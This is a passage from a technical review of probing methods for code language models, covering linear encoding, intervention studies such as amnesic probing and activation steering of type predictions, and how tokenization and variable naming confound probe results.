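The cost therefore rises whenever a head contains fewer than half of the added relations. Even the best heads recover less than half of all syntactic relations, so some increase would be normal even if they treated identifiers like any other token. The missing relations may also be in other heads in the same layer. There is good evidence for the criticism of the 0.3 threshold, but not for the claim that the connections are absent.

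### Is tree distance the right thing to measure?

Ma and colleagues object to using the number of steps in the AST to measure how closely two code elements are related. In one of their examples, the parameter `b` is four steps from both the parameter `c` and `return`, but a programmer would say that two parameters of the same function are more closely related than a parameter and a `return`.

This objection applies to the tree-distance task too. Its keywords include `if`, `def`, `while` and `class`, and the same distance means different things after different keywords. For example, distance 3 can indicate one side of a comparison after `if` and a parameter after `def`. A model could sensibly keep these constructions in separate regions, yet DirectProbe could count those regions as extra clusters. Running the test for one keyword at a time would avoid this.

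Ma and colleagues propose four other tasks:

- **Node pairs:** do two nodes belong to the same small subtree of the AST?
- **Token roles:** what grammatical role does a token have? A parenthesis around an `if` condition, for example, gets a different label from one around a method's arguments. There are 36 labels for Java and 33 for C and C++.
- **Direct relations:** does one piece of code directly follow another when the program runs, decide whether it runs, or supply a value it uses?
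- **Indirect relations:** does a piece of code belong to the same network of dependencies as another, even if many steps separate them?

Seven models were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Scores on node pairs exceeded 0.7 at various layers. The models did worse on direct relations, and control flow was the hardest of these.

These tasks avoid step counts but bring back the problem DirectProbe was meant to solve. The probe learns how to weight the tokens in each piece of code, then passes the result through a trained non-linear network, so it has ample capacity to learn a task by itself. An earlier version of the study, *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022), compared CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with randomly initialized copies. On node pairs, pre-training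 improved the starting vectors by only about 3% to 6%, and the benefit grew in deeper layers. On token roles, it made the starting vectors 5% to 10% worse. The earlier version also notes that a probe can partly solve the node-pair task from the tokens' positions. The seven-model version includes no untrained copies, so its high scores are harder to attribute to pre-training.

### Newer evidence on linear encoding

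Research on language models has found evidence both for and against linear encoding, depending on the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists a linear feature for security vulnerabilities in code in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a circular arrangement for the days of the week in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. According to the survey, evidence that one feature is encoded linearly doesn't justify assuming that another is. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether data flow, tree distance and program correctness are encoded linearly.

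Linear probes clearly work for some properties of code. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* reports that linear probes decode four hard properties of programs from agents' hidden states. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicts whether a model will solve a programming task before it writes any code. Neither result shows that relations between tokens are also linear.

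Some researchers still justify linear probes by citing the general hypothesis, as *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) does when it uses linear regression to predict code metrics from hidden states. For English, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that probes like Hewitt and Manning's depend on the same hypothesis, and that researchers have developed non-linear alternatives. It also cites evidence that such probes can fail on sentences made of nonsense words, which suggests that they rely on shallow cues, a problem that a non-linear probe wouldn't solve.

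### Do larger models encode less?

Anand and colleagues' results give mixed support to their claim that models with billions of weights encode significantly less about code than models with a few hundred million. On tree distance, GraphCodeBERT's average accuracy is 0.71 and CodeGen's is 0.57 when the partner can be any token, but both average 0.61 when the partner is an identifier. On data flow, CodeGen averages 0.80, below GraphCodeBERT's 0.86 but above the 0.78 of the much smaller CodeT5.

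These models also differ in more than size. CodeGen is a decoder, so its hidden states for `if` and `x` are identical in `if x:` and `if x == y:` when the preceding code is the same, but the correct distances between the two tokens are 2 and 3, respectively. An encoder can use the `==` to tell these cases apart. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to compare models with the same architecture and training, and choose tokens late enough that a decoder has already processed the relevant code.

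Ma and colleagues found no clear advantage for two larger decoders, StarCoder and CodeLlama, over the small models, but this does not show that the larger models encode less syntax. They suggest that syntax may be harder to detect among the 4,096 or 6,144 numbers in these models' hidden states. The best layer can also differ between models, so a comparison at a single depth can favour one over another. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin et al. (2025) predicted AST nodes most accurately from the earliest layers of two code models, and accuracy fell before recovering in the higher layers.

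The claim is best treated as a result about models released between 2020 and 2023. Anand and colleagues tested no model with more than 3.7 billion weights. They suggested that the failures might be a fundamental limit of transformers on coding tasks, but this is hard to reconcile with what transformer-based coding agents have done since. In 2026, Wu and colleagues cited the claim as a reason for studying only small encoders, but did not retest it.

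## The case for testing probes by intervention

Baselines, checks on the target vectors and cluster counts all concern what a researcher can recover from a network's hidden states, but they don't show whether the network uses that information. Researchers who favour interventions therefore test a claim about how the network works by changing the hidden states, or the meaning of the programs, and checking whether the results change as the claim predicts.

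### Decodable information that a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task. The networks read pairs of English sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In one version of the data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks decide. A probe of one network trained on this data still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the same kind of network was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%.

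Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these vectors with random ones, the probe's accuracy on a network trained on all the ordinary pairs fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Training evidently doesn't erase information just because the task doesn't require it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a network uses a property by removing it. They train a linear probe with weights W and then apply a projection P that deletes everything the probe relies on:

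h′ = Ph, where WPh = 0 for every hidden state h

They train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's own output layer then predicts each word from the reduced hidden state. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions instead. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted, before | After removal | After random removal |
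|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The last row is the best example of the difference between information a probe can decode and information the model uses. A probe finds the start of a phrase quite well, yet removing this information does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer and no longer need it at the output layer. The result also depends on the input. When the word was hidden from BERT, as in its training, removing the information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the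 damage from removal, but six is too few to rule out a correlation.

### Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard change the programming language without changing the hidden states, to test whether a probe reads a program's state from the network or works it out from a record of the text.

Their language is a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language in which programs control a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The simplified version has five instructions and no loops or conditions. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Each program was preceded by five pairs of grids, which showed the world before and after the program ran but not the states in between. By the end of training, the transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

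Jin and Rinard averaged the network's hidden states over all layers as it wrote each program, and trained probes on these averages to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They used the geometric mean of the three accuracies as a single score. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs rose together (R² = 0.90). The network was probably not just recalling states from its training data, since that data didn't include the results of programs shorter than six instructions. After one to five instructions, the largest probe still got the robot's direction right at least 86.8% of the time.

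Jin and Rinard give the instructions new meanings, rerun the programs, and train new probes to predict the new states from the old hidden states. Random labels would be a poor control because they have no connection to the program, so even a probe that works out states from the text would fail to predict them.

| Instruction | "Flipped" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Move | Turn left |
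| Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| Turn right | Turn left | Move |
| Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |
| Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". The robot ends up one square east under the original meanings and one square west under the flipped ones. It ends up one square north, facing west, under the adversarial meanings. If the hidden states only record the text, a probe should learn any of these versions equally well. If the network has already computed the states under the original meanings, a probe for either of the other versions has to convert them, which should lower its score.

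| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe does worse on the new meanings. For the linear probe, the gap in performance between the original and flipped meanings also grew as the network got better at writing programs (R² = 0.87). Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represents what programs do and that the probes don't learn all of it themselves.

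However, the adversarial comparison is less fair than it looks. Two of the five instructions turn the robot under the original meanings, and four do under the adversarial ones. If all instructions are equally common, the chance that the robot still faces its starting direction after one instruction falls from 60% to 20%. The adversarial version would therefore also be harder for a probe that works from a record of the text.

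The flipped version is just as hard as the original, but the prompt contains the final grids, which come from the original meanings, so even a plain record of the text favours the original states. Jin and Rinard ran a further experiment with blank final grids. Probes did best on the state one instruction back, where the drop from original to flipped was only 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 points for the three probes. The adversarial drops were still 9.1, 15.1 and 4.8 points. For the linear probe, the drop was mostly in the robot's direction, which the extra turns would affect most.

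Jin and Rinard point out that a probe can often get the flipped states by mirroring the original ones, and that blank grids are unlike anything in the network's training. The small drop in the flipped version therefore doesn't refute them, but it leaves the adversarial version as their main evidence in this setting. That version needs a replacement language with as many turns as the original. The design also can't show that the network uses the states it represents, because it doesn't change anything in the network.

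### Steering a model's type predictions

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, change the model's hidden states. They study how models predict types, which are optional labels such as `int` and `str` in Python and TypeScript code. They start with real programs for which a model correctly predicts a missing type, then rename variables, rename types or delete other type labels until the model gets it wrong. None of these edits changes the type the model should predict. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a hallucination.

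They then compute a steering vector for each layer:

v = average of (h_original − h_edited)

Here h is the hidden state of the last token before the prediction, and the average covers hundreds of pairs of programs. The researchers add v to the model's hidden states, usually at five neighbouring layers, as it processes other edited programs. The test contains only programs that the model gets wrong, so the model's accuracy without steering is zero.

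Steering the middle layers of five models corrected 50% to 60% of the errors on TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less. The table shows the exact percentage of errors corrected for a one-billion-parameter StarCoder model, as given in the first version of the paper (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024).

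| Edits | Test language | Vector from the same language | Vector from the other language | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | Python | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Types renamed | TypeScript | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Variables renamed | Python | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| Variables renamed | TypeScript | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| All edits | Python | 36 | 27 | 16 |
| All edits | TypeScript | 51 | 34 | 11 |

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have learned a robust way of predicting types, which Python and TypeScript share but which unusual code fails to activate. The results for renamed types support this well, but those for renamed variables don't. When variables are renamed, steering barely outperforms a random vector, and on TypeScript the vector from Python does worse than a random one. Renaming variables is also the edit that best tests whether a model predicts a type from how the program uses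 a variable or from the variable's name.

The steering vector may not represent types. It is the difference between the model's activations on ordinary code and on strangely edited code, so adding it may only make the later layers process edited code as if it were ordinary. Researchers could test this by computing a second vector from edited programs on which the model's prediction stays correct. If the second vector repaired as many errors as the first, the effect would come from the edits rather than from the types.

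Steering also worked less well when the wrong prediction would have passed a type checker (a correlation of −0.69). Many of these predictions were correct but vague, such as `any`, or `dict` in place of `Config`. Lucchetti and Guha infer that their vector switches type prediction on but doesn't control how precise the predicted types are.

### An answer the probe can read before the model can

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measure how much earlier a probe can read an answer than the rest of the model can use it. They work with short Python programs like this one:

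```
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
```

The prompt ends just before the final value of a variable, which is always a single digit (here `a` is 5). Chen and colleagues take the last token's hidden state after every layer and test it in two ways. The first is a linear probe with a class for each digit and one for longer answers. In the second, which they call context-stripped decoding, they run the model on the question without the program, insert the hidden state at the layer it came from, and run the remaining layers. The question alone makes the model favour the digit 1, so they subtract the scores the model gives without the inserted state.

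In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe first gave the right digit an average of 10.7 layers before the first layer where both methods did. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the model's depth. By definition, the gap can't be negative, and a chance correct answer from the probe at an early layer would widen it. But the gap stayed at about 10 layers when Chen and colleagues required right answers at two or three layers in a row.

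The next table covers the Qwen programs for which the probe found the right digit at some layer. "Usable" means that both methods were right at the same layer. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Usable, output right | Usable, output wrong | Never usable, settled on a wrong digit | Never usable, unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
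| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| The same loop written out line by line | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

On nested function calls, the probe of the best layer was 72.2% accurate, but the model gave the right digit for only about 30% of the programs. Either the model often encodes the answer but doesn't use it in its output, or the probe does part of the calculation. The second explanation is plausible because the probe trains on the correct answers to programs built from the same few patterns. Probing an untrained copy of the model on the same programs would help distinguish these explanations.

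Further interventions support the first explanation for some programs. When the answer had been usable at some layer but the output was wrong, Chen and colleagues mixed the hidden state from that layer into a later one, at a weight of 30%. This corrected 47.8% of the outputs on average, so later layers had apparently overwritten a good answer. When the answer never became usable, mixing the hidden state from the first layer where the probe succeeded into one of the last layers corrected 22% to 38% of the outputs.

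They also examined why a loop is easier for the model than the same steps written out. The probe finds the answer at about the same depth in both, but the written-out version reaches the usable stage less often. For 70 pairs in which the written-out version failed, they copied in the output of the feed-forward part of layers 25 and 26 from the loop version. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's score but corrected only 13 outputs. Copying layer 26 alone closed 59.8% of the gap, and copying it from an unrelated program closed 29.5%, so about half of the single-layer effect didn't depend on using the matching program.

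Context-stripped decoding may underestimate how much of a hidden state the model can use, because the remaining layers normally also have access to the program. Among programs without a usable layer, the model still gave the right digit 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the value-passing task, the figure was 41.1% when the probe had found the answer. A hidden state that isn't enough by itself may still contribute to the right output when combined with the program text.

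### Objections to interventions

An edited hidden state may be unlike anything the network normally produces, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the property. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states to erase information about grammatical relations between words. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop did not depend on which directions were removed. Chen and colleagues corrected 47.8% of outputs by mixing 30% of an earlier hidden state into a later one, but only 10.4% when they replaced the later state completely. Even the mixture made between 4% and 40% of correct outputs wrong, depending on the task.

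Disturbing a network can also produce the right output by accident. Random vectors corrected up to 31% of the errors in one test by Lucchetti and Guha, who warn that any disturbance might trigger a backup mechanism in the network. Random controls show how large such effects are, provided the random change is as big as the real one.

Another objection is that interventions suffer from the same confounds as probes. If long programs tend to contain loops, removing the directions that predict loops will also remove some information about length, and that loss might be what worsens performance. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully with 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% with grammatical relations, so the intervention had removed more than the intended property. The check is lenient,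 since retraining with the labels raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret too. Linear removal can leave the property encoded non-linearly, which matters if Anand and colleagues are right about code models. The network may also have used the information at an earlier layer.

Successfully steering a model with an added vector can show that a direction is able to control the output without showing that the network normally relies on it. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered three code models towards particular programming languages and libraries. The vectors often kept their influence even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice, where they were competing with whatever the model would otherwise have used to follow the prompt.

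Many claims about probes can be tested without an intervention. Developers who rank candidate programs with a correctness probe need its scores to be accurate on new programs, whether or not the model uses the same signal. A comparison with an untrained network is enough to show that training makes syntax easier to decode. Researchers need an intervention when they claim that a model gives an output because it represents a particular property. Even then, they often need a probe first. Elazar and colleagues use probes to find the directions they remove, so their method doesn't apply to a property that no probe can decode.

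## Does the way code is written and tokenized change the result?

A researcher can rename a variable or add a space without changing what a program does. The shape of the syntax tree, the complexity and the types all stay the same, so the correct answers to most probing tasks do too. But the model's input changes, because the tokenizer may split the new text in different places.

### When subtokens and code tokens don't line up

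The list in the three-line snippet could be named `sortedLst` instead of `l`. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), which measures how code models react to such changes, uses `sortedLst` as an example. The table shows how one tokenizer splits this name and another of the paper's examples, with ␣ marking a space.

| Code | Subtokens |
|---|---|
| `sortedLst` | `␣sorted`, `L`, `st` |
| `sorted_lst` | `␣sorted`, `_lst` |
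| `.factorial` | `.factor`, `ial` |
| `. factorial` | `.`, `␣factorial` |

If every other code token is a single subtoken, the snippet has 15 subtokens with `sortedLst` and 14 with `sorted_lst`. Both versions have 13 code tokens and a complexity of 3. But a probe that averages all the hidden states gives the list's name 20% of the weight with `sortedLst` and 14% with `sorted_lst`. A probe that reads the name's last subtoken uses the hidden state at `st` in the first version and at `_lst` in the second.

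The `.factorial` example is harder to handle because the subtoken `.factor` contains all of one code token and part of the next. Troshin and Chirkova assign each subtoken to a single code token, which works for `get` and `Status`, but neither choice is fully correct for `.factor`. Some tokenizers also put `():` and the following line break into one subtoken. If `(`, `)` and `:` all receive that subtoken's hidden state, *AST-Probe* will predict a distance of zero between them, regardless of the tree's structure.

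*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, measures the two problems separately, using the share of AST leaves whose start and end both fall on subtoken boundaries and the share of names that need more than one subtoken. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) finds that punctuation marks in code often end in the middle of a subtoken. *LangMAP* (2026), a method for adapting tokenizers to each language, increased the share of aligned leaves in all 72 combinations of tokenizer and programming language. The average gain was 2.7 percentage points overall but only 0.3 for keywords, probably because most keywords were already aligned.

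### One vector from several subtokens

Hernández López and colleagues average the hidden states of a code token's subtokens, which can affect the distances their probe, *AST-Probe*, relies on. Suppose every subtoken's hidden state has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. The squared distance between two code tokens of one subtoken each is then 1 + 1 = 2. If one of them splits into four subtokens instead, its average has a squared length of 1/4, and the squared distance falls to 1.25. *AST-Probe* cuts the tree where the distance is largest, so it would be less likely to cut next to a long name.

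The real effect should be smaller, since the parts of a name have similar hidden states and the learned projection can remove some of the differences. The effect also can't explain CodeBERT's lead over its random version, because both receive the same subtokens. But it could distort comparisons between models with different tokenizers. Li and colleagues found that even models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 4, often share less than half of their vocabulary.

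Using a single subtoken avoids this shrinkage, but then it matters which one is used. In a decoder, only the last subtoken can represent the whole name, while in an encoder any of them can.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a code token. Anand and colleagues used the token lists that came with their dataset, which split `**kwargs` into `*`, `*` and `kwargs`. In Python, `*` unpacks a sequence and `**` unpacks a dictionary. Because the grammar treats `**` as one token, Anand and colleagues merged the two stars before probing.

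### What preprocessing removes

All the models that Troshin and Chirkova tested accept at most 512 subtokens, so they cropped longer inputs. A cropped method usually has no complete syntax tree, and a label computed from the full method may describe code the model never received. Cropping also depends on the tokenizer, so a method may fit into one model but lose its last lines in another. The second model's lower score would then look like weaker knowledge of code.

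Anand and colleagues instead kept only programs of fewer than 500 subtokens. Their labels always match the input, but their results apply only to fairly short functions, which tend to have simpler structures.

Both studies removed comments. This makes a test stricter, since a comment such as "returns a list of names" can reveal a type. It also makes the input less typical for a model like CodeBERT, which was trained on functions paired with descriptions.

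For six of their eight tasks, Troshin and Chirkova also removed line breaks from their Java code. Java programs run the same without them, but a model loses a cue to where statements end. This matters when interpreting another experiment, in which they hid parts of the code from PLBART, a model trained on code. Hiding the punctuation harmed nearly every task, and PLBART's results fell to about the level of BERT's or below. Hiding keywords made little difference, and replacing names with `var1`, `var2` and so on mattered mainly for predicting a variable's name.

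Troshin and Chirkova conclude that code models rely heavily on punctuation. But in code without line breaks, braces and semicolons are nearly the only things that mark where a block or statement ends. Without them, even a perfect parser may be unable to recover the syntax tree. The experiment may therefore overstate how much the models depend on punctuation in normally formatted code.

### How far do hidden states move?

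Li and colleagues tested nine models on bug fixing, summarization and translation between Java and Python. They rewrote the code using 24 rules, six that changed naming style and 18 that changed spacing. When a rule changed a program, the model's output switched between correct and incorrect in 9.3% of cases for naming rules and 8.3% for spacing rules.

The switches were more common when a rule changed how the tokenizer split at least one name. With naming rules, the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was 10.6% when a split changed and 6.6% when none did. This suggests that tokenization matters, but program length could explain part of the difference, because longer programs contain more names and more opportunities for error.

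Li and colleagues also compared this model's hidden states before and after each change, reading the last subtoken of the changed text. The cosine similarity was almost zero at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the last layer. They conclude that the problem starts in the early layers. But the near-zero similarity at the input is unsurprising, because it compares the starting vectors of different subtokens, such as `st` and `_lst`. The high similarity in the middle layers is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since Diera and colleagues found that even randomly paired programs have high cosine similarity in Qwen2.5-Coder. The same caution applies to Yin et al., who found that the middle layers changed least when they renamed variables.

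Rewriting code also changes more than its subtokens. On GitHub, Python code with a space between empty parentheses, `( )`, is about a thousand times rarer than `()`, so a model may react to the unusual style rather than to the new subtokens. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of hardware code, reports that adding redundant parentheses made 21.8% of one model's correct answers wrong and 27.0% of another's, but that its experiment can't separate the effect of tokenization from those of learned style and other causes.

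A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only how it is tokenized. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives models the same string of bytes as different sequences of subtokens. The resulting hidden states differed little in the early and middle layers and more in the final layer. If code probes behave similarly, results from a middle layer should depend less on tokenization than results from the last layer.

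### TypeProbe: the same programs in two languages

Gorgone and Carcassi built their data for *TypeProbe* (2026) to test whether a probe tracks types or the way a language writes them. They generated 90,000 programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without. Names and values differ at random between the versions. Each program defines two functions and calls one of them, with part of its name missing:

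```
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1
def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)
n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

Here the answer is `f_a`, because `n` is a number and `f_b` needs something with a length. The eight types are strings, booleans, integers, floating-point numbers, and lists of each.

Gorgone and Carcassi trained linear probes on every layer of SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion) to predict which function is missing from a program, the type of its argument, and the type of its result. Both models are decoders that can fill a gap in code. The prompt gives the code before the gap, then the code after it, and then a marker where the model starts writing the missing part. The probes read the hidden state at this marker, so they can use information about the argument `n` even though `n` comes after the gap in the program.

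They then tested the same probes on programs with misleading names. Each variable's name contains a wrong type, such as `var_str` for an integer, and function names contain wrong return types. The next table gives selectivity (×100) for the argument's type, first with ordinary names and then with misleading ones.

| Model | Probe trained on | Java | Annotated Python | Plain Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
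| CodeLlama | Java | 87 → 74 | 77 → 36 | 73 → 39 |
| CodeLlama | Annotated Python | 61 → 41 | 86 → 64 | 82 → 58 |
| CodeLlama | Plain Python | 47 → 28 | 83 → 48 | 84 → 61 |
| SantaCoder | Java | 87 → 71 | 68 → 51 | 64 → 53 |
| SantaCoder | Annotated Python | 48 → 27 | 86 → 70 | 73 → 48 |
| SantaCoder | Plain Python | 73 → 53 | 86 → 77 | 85 → 76 |

These are the corresponding figures for the type of the result:

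| Model | Probe trained on | Java | Annotated Python | Plain Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Java | 91 → 80 | 45 → 25 | 4 → −4 |
| CodeLlama | Annotated Python | 84 → 77 | 83 → 69 | 20 → −3 |
| CodeLlama | Plain Python | 45 → 25 | 74 → 55 | 44 → 32 |
| SantaCoder | Java | 83 → 72 | 70 → 54 | 15 → 2 |
| SantaCoder | Annotated Python | 77 → 53 | 79 → 68 | 17 → −2 |
| SantaCoder | Plain Python | 53 → 27 | 54 → 39 | 40 → 32 |

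Gorgone and Carcassi conclude that both models represent types in a way that Java and Python share, even when the code contains no annotations. The best evidence for this is the transfer from plain Python to Java, because the probe was trained on code without written types. But both languages put strings in quotation marks and usually write floating-point numbers with a decimal point, so a probe could recognize the form of the value assigned to `n` in either language even if the model had not inferred a type.

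The result's type is harder to infer from the text of plain Python code, because it depends on which function fits the argument. The probes scored 44 and 40, or roughly 57% and 53% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This is some evidence that the models combine the argument with the function's definition, although a word like `len` in a function already suggests that the result is an integer.

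In plain Python, the probes were close to chance at choosing the missing function. They scored 12 for CodeLlama and 4 for SantaCoder, on a scale where 0 is chance and 50 is perfect. On Java they scored 50 and 47. The type of the argument was easy to decode from the plain Python hidden states, even though these barely revealed which function was to be called.

### Why selectivity here is little more than accuracy

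Hewitt and Liang give every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe that can memorize labels loses selectivity. Gorgone and Carcassi instead draw a new random label for each occurrence. Memorizing the training labels is then useless on new programs, and with eight equally likely labels any probe's expected accuracy is

Σ P(probe answers k) × 1/8 = 1/8

since its answers always add up to a probability of one. This is true of a linear probe, a huge network and a lookup table alike. Selectivity is therefore accuracy minus 12.5 points, and it doesn't penalize a probe for being able to memorize. A selectivity of 87 corresponds to about 99.5% accuracy.

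CodeLlama's reported selectivity for result types in Java is 91, which exceeds the limit of 87.5 that Gorgone and Carcassi give for a control at chance. The control must have scored below 10%, which is hard to explain by chance with so many examples.

The stated reason for the change is that names and values are random in every program. Hewitt and Liang's version wouldn't work at this position anyway, because the probe always reads the same marker, so every program would get the same label. A better control would assign random labels to something that recurs, such as the pair of function bodies in a program. If a probe could learn those labels, it could also get types right by recognizing familiar functions. The tests across languages partly make up for the lack of this control, since a probe that had memorized details of Java syntax should fail on Python.

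### What misleading names show

The largest drop in the table for arguments is from 77 to 36 (about 90% to 49% in accuracy), for a CodeLlama probe trained on Java and tested on annotated Python. On Java, the same probe fell only from 87 to 74. Misleading names interfere with the probe even when the correct type is written in the code. But the probe doesn't just read the type from the name, because then it would always be wrong.

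The size of the fall isn't typical of code models. With SantaCoder, the same transfer fell by 17 points, from 68 to 51. When a probe is tested on another language, the hidden states may already lie close to its boundaries between types, where a small shift is enough to change its prediction.

The drop also combines two effects, because names such as `var_str` are both misleading and unlike the names in the probe's training data. They may also split into more subtokens. Gorgone and Carcassi report no test with names that are equally unfamiliar but neutral.

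In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) probed five models for the role of a variable, such as accumulating values or keeping the best one found so far. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random variable with the role above a random one without it. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.017, to between 0.878 and 0.887. A baseline that used only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, just below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the renaming had removed the cue.

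Together, the studies suggest that misleading names harm the probes more than the absence of helpful names does. The comparison is loose, however, because Vasson and colleagues renamed only one variable and left the other names and the comments in place. The metrics also differ. AUROC stays the same when all scores rise equally, but accuracy with fixed boundaries, as used in *TypeProbe*, can change.

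Average scores also don't always show that some answers became right while others became wrong. In the study of hardware code, neutral names raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's overall accuracy by 9.8 points, yet 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong. Researchers who rename variables should therefore report how many of a probe's predictions change.

A model can reasonably be sensitive to names, because programmers usually choose names that fit. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes names as useful signals that are not guaranteed to be correct. This sensitivity is a problem for a probe result when a researcher claims that the hidden state represents a type independently of the name.

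### A marker split into four

In Gorgone and Carcassi's first experiments with CodeLlama, the tokenizer split the marker at the gap into four subtokens instead of treating it as one special token. None of their controls would have revealed this error, and they found it only after reviewers asked whether tokenization could be a confound. Correcting it made CodeLlama's probes more accurate, but the paper reports only the corrected results, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

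The error could lower a score in two ways. CodeLlama was trained to fill gaps when the input contains the special token, so it may treat a marker split into four pieces of ordinary text as part of the program. The probe would also read the hidden state at a fragment of the marker instead of at the position where the model predicts the missing name.

Accuracy on random labels would have stayed at chance with or without the error. Comparing the two models would have been misleading, because SantaCoder's better results would have looked like a difference in what the models had learned. Printing the subtokens that the model actually receives can catch such mistakes, as can letting it fill some gaps to see whether it behaves as expected.

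### Tokenization during training: evidence from arithmetic

All these tests change the input to an already trained model. A tokenizer also determines what a model has to predict at each training step, which could affect what the model represents. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two effects in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, though their experiment used three-digit addition, not code.

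One study trained small transformers in four versions, in which the numbers in the question and the numbers in the answer were each written as either whole tokens or separate digits. Linear probes then read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. The digits were in reverse order so that the model could work out each one without knowing those that came later.

When the answer was tokenized as separate digits, the probes could decode only the digit due next, and accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. When the answer was a single token, all three digits could be decoded by the last layer. The form of the question made little difference. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a model computes what its next output token requires and has no direct need to compute more.

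The question's form mattered more when the digits were in normal order, where the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from later digits. Among models that wrote the answer as separate digits, probe accuracy for the second digit was 0.29 when the question also used separate digits and 0.69 when it used whole numbers. For the third digit, accuracy was 0.13 and 0.56 respectively. These figures weaken the claim that the input hardly matters.

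Baeumel and colleagues expect similar effects for names in code but have not tested this. If they are right, a model that writes `getStatus` as one token may represent the whole name before writing it, while a model that writes `get` first may not. A probe at that position would then find a difference caused by the models' tokenizers, not their knowledge of programs.

### The comparison that would settle it

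To find out how much a particular result depends on input encoding, a researcher could run the same model and probe on four versions of every test program:

- the original text with its usual subtokens
- the same text cut into different subtokens
- the program with neutral names
- the program with misleading names that have as many subtokens as the neutral ones

The difference between the first two versions measures the effect of the token splits alone, while the difference between neutral and misleading names measures the effect of what the names mean. A model can also perform worse on unusual splits because they were rare in its training data, so the researcher should choose splits that the tokenizer produces in other contexts, such as `factorial` as a single token.

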